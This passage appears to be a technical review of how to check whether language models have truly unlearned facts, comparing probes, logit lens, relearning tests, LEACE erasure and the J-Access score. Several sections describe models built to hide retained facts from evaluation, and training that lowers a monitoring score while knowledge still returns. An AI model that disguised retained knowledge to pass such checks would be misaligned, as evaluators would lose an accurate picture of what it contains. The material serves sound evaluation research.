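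Three internal measures did separate them. Kaleem trained linear probes on some people and tested them on others, so that a probe could not simply memorise which name goes with which city. With the logit lens, he took the highest log-probability of the right city in the middle layers. For relearning, he fine-tuned each model on half of the forgotten people and measured how much its accuracy rose on the other half, compared with fine-tuning on people from the control group. The table gives the AUROC against the reference model:

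| Measure | Frozen-layer models | NPO, GPT-2 | NPO, Qwen3 | RMU, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.81–0.89 | 0.52–0.61 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens, middle layers | 0.88–1.00 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relearning | 0.65–0.80 | 0.61–0.69 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |

For NPO on GPT-2, the probe values cover every layer Kaleem tested.

The measurements succeeded on frozen-layer models partly because the hidden states below the trained layers are the same as the full model's, so the logit lens only had to find a fact that training had not changed. The probes at the last layer passed a harder test because they read the city after the trained layers had suppressed it.

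### Where probes and relearning disagree

The measures gave conflicting results on the real unlearning methods. On Qwen3, probe accuracy on the forgotten cities was 10% for both the RMU model and the reference model, and 11% to 17% for NPO. But both kinds of unlearned model relearned the held-out cities faster than the reference model did.

The disagreement is clear for RMU, where an AUROC of 0.82 is far from chance, but much weaker for NPO on Qwen3. Kaleem takes probe values of 0.57 to 0.62 as a sign that the facts are gone and relearning values of 0.58 to 0.61 as a sign that they are still there. All these values lie within about two standard deviations of 0.5.

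Kaleem also placed the models on a scale where 0 is the reference model and 1 is the full model. NPO scored at most 0.11 for probes at layer 21 and between 0.70 and 0.84 for relearning. But the full model already answers almost every question, so it has little accuracy left to gain, and 1 is a poor point of comparison for relearning. RMU scored 3.2. Kaleem calls the scale unstable where the full and reference models barely differ, and he measured relearning in only one run of the reference model.

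The logit lens shows that NPO and RMU work differently. NPO lowered the correct city's signal throughout the upper half of the network, to below its level in the reference model. RMU left part of the signal in the middle layers, and unlike in the frozen-layer models, the signal did not fall towards the output.

*Distance Is Not Enough* supports the relearning result in larger models. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, made Llama models unlearn TOFU authors and then trained them further on the retain set alone, which contains none of the forgotten answers. They measured extraction strength, a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the original answer a model can complete from its beginning. The table gives it before and after the further training, averaged over three sizes of forget set:

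| Model | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.064 → 0.063 | 0.064 → 0.071 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 → 0.284 | 0.120 → 0.331 |
| NPO | 0.126 → 0.215 | 0.082 → 0.108 |
| RMU | 0.105 → 0.412 | 0.054 → 0.123 |

The reference model hardly changed, so the retain set did not teach the missing answers. Gradient ascent had badly damaged the smaller model's general ability, and some of that model's gain may come from repairing the damage. Such repair can't explain much of the RMU model's gain, because its general ability score rose only from 0.56 to 0.60.

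This kind of recovery affects Kaleem's control too. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes how fine-tuning on sentences with the same format but different names can bring back forgotten answers. Kaleem's control group shares its sentence templates with the forget set. If fine-tuning on the control group already restored some cities, subtracting that recovery made the relearning gain look too small.

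### How a fact can be missing from the hidden states and still return quickly

A probe tests the hidden states at one layer, whereas relearning tests how small a change to the weights brings the answer back, so a model can fail the probe test and pass the relearning test.

Part of the explanation for the RMU model is that training changed only the MLPs in layers 18 to 20 of Qwen3, counting from 0. The hidden states entering layer 18 are therefore the same as the full model's, just as in a frozen-layer model, and a probe there would give the same result as before unlearning. Kaleem's probes at layer 21 and at the last layer show only that information about the city no longer gets through the altered layers. Fine-tuning may simply have let that information through again.

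NPO changed all the layers, so it needs a different explanation. Suppose the full model has one MLP neuron for each person. When the person's name produces a signal s above a threshold θ, the neuron fires and adds that person's city to the residual stream. If unlearning raises θ above every s, no neuron fires and no layer's hidden state contains the city, but the weights still connect each name to its city. Fine-tuning on 24 people lowers θ, which also brings back the cities of the other 24. Lowering θ recovers no cities in the reference model, because its weights never contained those connections.

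Kaleem did not look for such a mechanism, though he also suggests that the weights may still be close to the full model's. The example is consistent with Xiao and colleagues' finding that relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change along the dominant components, which many inputs share.

### Answers less probable than ignorance would make them

The reference model gave the right city an average log-probability of −9.0 in GPT-2 and −11.4 in Qwen3. All the unlearned models gave it a much lower one. The GPT-2 frozen-layer models averaged −46 and −28, and the two NPO runs averaged −33 and −36. The AUROC against the reference model was between 0.10 and 0.17 for every unlearned model, including those that the probes could not distinguish from the reference model.

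Some of this is general damage, which also affects people in the control group. The table separates the two effects, as average changes in log-probability:

| Model | Control group, compared with the reference model | Additional drop for forgotten people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, only last layer trained | −14.1 | −22.7 |
| GPT-2, last three layers trained | −10.0 | −8.6 |
| GPT-2, NPO | −15.9 and −16.8 | −7.8 and −9.7 |
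| Qwen3, only last layer trained | −20.6 and −21.4 | −38.8 and −39.4 |
| Qwen3, last seven layers trained | −13.4 | −44.3 |
| Qwen3, NPO | −10.0 to −14.6 | −13.2 to −31.5 |
| Qwen3, RMU | −1.2 | −6.7 |

NPO's formula helps explain the size of the drop, because it doesn't stop training when the log-probability reaches the level of a model that doesn't know the answers. Kaleem used β = 0.1, and the full model gave the right answers a probability close to 1. With these values, NPO still pushes with 58% of the strength of gradient ascent when the log-probability has fallen to −9, the reference model's level in GPT-2, and with 5% at −36.

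The reference model is essential for this test. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 12 cities would give the right one a log-probability of −2.5. The reference model gives it a far lower one, presumably because fine-tuning taught it to name some city with high confidence. An evaluator who compared the reference model with an even guess would wrongly conclude that the model was suppressing the answer.

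A very low probability for the right city shows that a model differs from the reference model, but it doesn't prove that the model still contains the fact. Training could have lowered the probabilities of all 12 cities for the forgotten people without using any information about which one is right. If a model ranked the right city last of the 12 much more often than chance, it would have to contain that information. Kaleem's log-probabilities would allow this test, but he does not report it.

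The pattern also appears on TOFU. Dorna and colleagues combined several measures into a forgetting score from 0 to 1, and the reference model scored 0.31. Judged by closeness to the reference model, SimNPO did best with 0.32, and gradient difference, which had the highest score at 0.97, did much worse.

### Leftover knowledge and deliberate disguise

Kaleem cites a second study, Yang and Yeung's *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026), as independent evidence of such over-suppression, but the number he quotes means the opposite. Yang and Yeung taught invented facts to nine small models from five families, with five runs each. For every run, they trained a reference model on the same data without the forget set. They examined 820 unlearned models.

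Many of these models resembled the reference model on the phrasings used in training. On new phrasings, however, the negative log-probability of their answers was on average 2.82 lower than for facts no model had learned. This makes the answers about 17 times more probable, so the models had kept some of the knowledge. A separate result does agree with Kaleem, since gradient ascent and NPO pushed the probability of answers far below the reference model's level.

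Yang and Yeung also tested their criteria on models with known contents. The criteria set fixed limits for damage to other facts and for a test in which the model relearns the forgotten ones. The reference model met all the conditions in only 1 of 45 runs. Even the full model, which had learned the retain set, met the limit for the retain set in only 4. Repeating the reference model's training on the same data changed the log-probabilities of individual facts by up to about 0.9 in a typical family and 2.9 in the noisiest one. A difference smaller than this between an unlearned model and a single reference model is therefore not evidence that unlearning failed.

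A more useful check compares the forgotten facts with similar facts that no model ever learned. It rejected the full model in all 45 runs and accepted the reference model in 44. Yang and Yeung then built models that hide facts in ways Kaleem did not cover. One sends questions about a forgotten name to the original model, which had not yet been taught any facts, and all other questions to the full model. The check missed the hidden facts in 10 of 45 runs. Another model subtracts 10 from the logits of the forgotten answers and changes nothing else. In 12 runs, it passed every test that did not involve further training.

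The second result limits what answer probabilities can show. Kaleem's test detects models that give an answer too low a probability, but a developer who knows the normal level could choose a penalty that lowers the probability only to that level. All the knowledge would remain, and a probe on the hidden states would find it easily.

TOFU poses another difficulty because its invented authors follow recognisable patterns, which let a reference model partly guess the answers. In Yang and Yeung's test with Phi-1.5, the negative log-probability was about 0.5 to 2 for the forgotten answers in the reference model and around 8 for comparable new questions. Even perfect unlearning could not have reached 8, so their check rejected all 16 unlearned models in each run. Kaleem avoids this problem by assigning the cities at random.

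But invented facts may be easier to unlearn than real ones. When Chew and colleagues applied NPO to real and invented faces and landmarks, the invented knowledge mostly disappeared in the first pass through the data, while knowledge from pretraining faded much more slowly. In the same study, RMU hid knowledge that the model could still use when asked in words. It lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions with an image from 75% to 5%, but only from 80% to 74% when the question named the subject.

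Kaleem's results come from two small models, 48 forgotten people and one-token answers. A longer answer could leave traces at several positions, and a well-known fact may be stored in more than one place. His frozen-layer models show that probes can detect a fact that survives intact in earlier layers, but not that they would detect one that unlearning has scattered or encoded nonlinearly.

### Erasing linear information with LEACE

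The frozen-layer models are known cases of suppression. For a known case of removal, Kaleem used LEACE, a formula that edits hidden states so that a linear classifier can no longer predict a chosen label from them, here the city.

The method depends on a simple equivalence, which *LEACE* (2023) proves. No linear classifier can do better than ignoring the hidden state, as measured by its average loss, exactly when all classes have the same average hidden state. It is therefore enough to make the averages equal. The formula is

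h′ = h − W⁺ P W (h − h̄)

where h̄ is the overall average. W rescales the space so that the hidden states vary equally in every direction, P projects onto the directions in which the class averages differ, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Among all edits that multiply by a matrix and add a constant, this one changes the hidden states least on average.

*MidSteer* (2026) shows that directional ablation of a concept's steering vector is equivalent to LEACE if there are two classes and the hidden states have a mean of zero and vary equally in all directions. Real hidden states vary far more in some directions than in others, so directional ablation can remove more than necessary.

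The guarantee concerns average loss, not rankings. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, two groups with equal averages can still have an AUROC other than 0.5. If one group scores −2, 1 and 1 and the other scores 0, 0 and 0, both average zero, but the first group scores higher in two thirds of the pairs.

After the erasure, Kaleem's probes had an accuracy of 0% at every layer, below the 8% expected from guessing. This is probably because he fitted LEACE on the same people he later used to test the probes. LEACE makes the average for each city equal the overall average, and there are only about four people per city. If one of four people lies 3 units to one side of that average, the other three must lie an average of 1 unit to the opposite side. A probe trained on those three then associates the city with the wrong direction for the fourth. The result is still consistent with successful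 erasure.

LEACE erases information from the hidden states at one layer and leaves the weights unchanged. It therefore provides a known answer for tests of what a layer's hidden states contain, but not for tests of how quickly a model would relearn the erased information.

### The drift ratio

In an earlier, unpublished version of his study, Kaleem had used a rule based on how far hidden states moved away from the full model's. The drift ratio is the average relative distance for people in the forget set, divided by the same distance for people in the control group. He counted a change as specific to the forgotten facts if the ratio was at least 1.5. The known cases showed that the rule does not work:

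| Model | GPT-2 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Full model after LEACE | 1.08–1.40 | 1.45 at layers 14 and 19, 1.56–1.83 from layer 21 |
| Reference model | 1.02–1.26 | not reported |
| Only last layer trained | not reported | 1.60 at the last layer |
| NPO | 1.04–1.33 | 1.04–1.24 |
| RMU | not reported | 2.9–3.4 |

The rule rejected the known erasure at every layer of GPT-2 and at some layers of Qwen3. It accepted a Qwen3 model in which 27 of 28 layers were unchanged. It also rejected GPT-2's reference model, which is the result unlearning is supposed to achieve. No other threshold would solve this, because in GPT-2 the ratios for erasure, NPO and the reference model overlap, and in Qwen3 the highest ratios belong to RMU, which relearned fastest.

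### Distance moved and information lost

The failure of the drift ratio matters for measurements based on steering directions because the distance hidden states move does not show whether a fact has been erased. Adding the same long vector to every hidden state moves them all far but preserves the differences between them. Removing a small component can erase a fact while barely moving the hidden states.

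A large projection on a suppression direction therefore shows that unlearning added a large vector, not that the model lost much information. The same is true of the jump in length at RMU's target layer. Measuring information loss at a layer requires comparing the hidden states of different facts, for example by training a new probe on the unlearned model.

Unlearning can also move a model in almost the right direction without giving it the hidden states of a retrained model. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) studied image classifiers that had to unlearn one class of pictures. It compared the average shift that unlearning caused with the shift from the original model to one retrained without that class. For the unlearning method SCRUB, the two shifts had a cosine of 0.93 on the forgotten class. Pairs of retrained models mostly scored between 0.93 and 0.96, so SCRUB's direction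 was almost right. But the centred kernel alignment between its hidden states and those of the retrained models was only 0.52, compared with about 0.80 between retrained models.

The high cosine may be weak evidence of where the hidden states ended up, because both shifts start from the same point. Suppose the original average is (10, 0, 0), the retrained one is (0, 3, 0) and the unlearned one is (0, 0, 3). The two new averages are perpendicular, but the shifts, (−10, 3, 0) and (−10, 0, 3), have a cosine of 0.92, almost entirely because both include the same large move away from the original average.

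Yong and colleagues also tested relearning, and they compared the unlearned models with several retrained ones, which Kaleem's test does not do. They fine-tuned each classifier on five pictures from the forgotten class. Seven of ten retrained models learned to recognise the class within the limit, after 44 to 48 passes through the data. Models unlearned with SSD needed 25 to 35 passes. Models unlearned with SCRUB needed only 4 or 5, but by then they no longer recognised any of the other classes. Fast relearning is therefore hard to interpret unless the model still works on the other classes.

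How far unlearning moves a model's weights is also a poor guide to how much knowledge returns after further training. Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.36 between the two across 30 usable models. A second score, which measures whether the changes fall on weights that are more active on forget data than on retain data, had a correlation of −0.78. But this is mostly because the score separates methods that delete selected weights from those that change all of them slightly. It hardly distinguishes between RMU, NPO and the gradient methods, which all scored near zero.

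### Forecasting recovery

An internal measure would be more useful if it could predict how easily forgotten answers return. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a score called J-Access could do this, using 398 unlearned TOFU models that Dorna and colleagues released.

The score uses the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that first multiplies the hidden state by the average Jacobian of the later layers, to estimate how those layers would transform it. Song and colleagues asked questions that pointed to a forgotten author without giving the name, and kept those to which the model did not respond with the name. A is the share of these questions for which part of the name still appeared among the lens's top ten tokens in the middle to late layers. The score is

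J-Access = (A_unlearned − A_reference) / (A_full − A_reference)

so 0 corresponds to the reference model and 1 to the full model. The median was 0.69, and 85% of the models were above the reference model. The median for NPO was 0, while it was 0.88 for RMU and 1.00 for ordinary training on "I don't know".

They then fine-tuned a selection of these models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others, with the reference model as a control. Models with a higher J-Access recovered in fewer training steps, with a rank correlation of −0.70. The correlation between J-Access and the share of answers that returned, after subtracting the reference model's share, was only 0.35. It fell to 0.18 among models that had passed a basic test of forgetting, where an internal check matters most.

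The score did no better than chance at predicting which individual answers would return (AUROC 0.50), and the best of the other predictors reached only 0.58. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning disables a retrieval route that many facts share, and that relearning a few of them restores it for all. In the neuron example, this route corresponds to the shared threshold θ. The state of θ determines how quickly the model recovers but contains no information about any particular person.

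Finally, they added a penalty on J-Access to the unlearning objective. If the score measured stored knowledge, lowering it should have reduced recovery. The table gives averages over three runs for the penalty, together with released models that had high or low Unlearning Depth Scores:

| Model | J-Access | General ability | Answers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 28.3% |
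| Penalty of 5 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 34.7% |
| Penalty of 10 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 38.7% |
| Gradient difference, high depth score | 0.09 | 0.56 | 2.5% |
| Gradient difference, low depth score | 0.62 | 0.44 | 80.0% |

The penalty lowered J-Access, but more answers returned. The training only has to make the name unreadable through this lens. If the lens reads the first coordinate of a hidden state, changing (3, 0) to (0, 3) lowers its reading to zero. A few steps of fine-tuning can then train later layers to use the second coordinate instead.

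The penalty was not very effective even at lowering J-Access. With three runs per setting, it is uncertain how much the penalty increased recovery, but there is no sign that it reduced recovery. In the models trained without the penalty, low J-Access went along with little recovery, so the score was informative when training did not directly optimize it. A developer who trains 50 versions without the penalty and releases the one with the lowest score is also optimizing for a low score, though less strongly. That version would still need a relearning test on facts the developer had not used to choose it.
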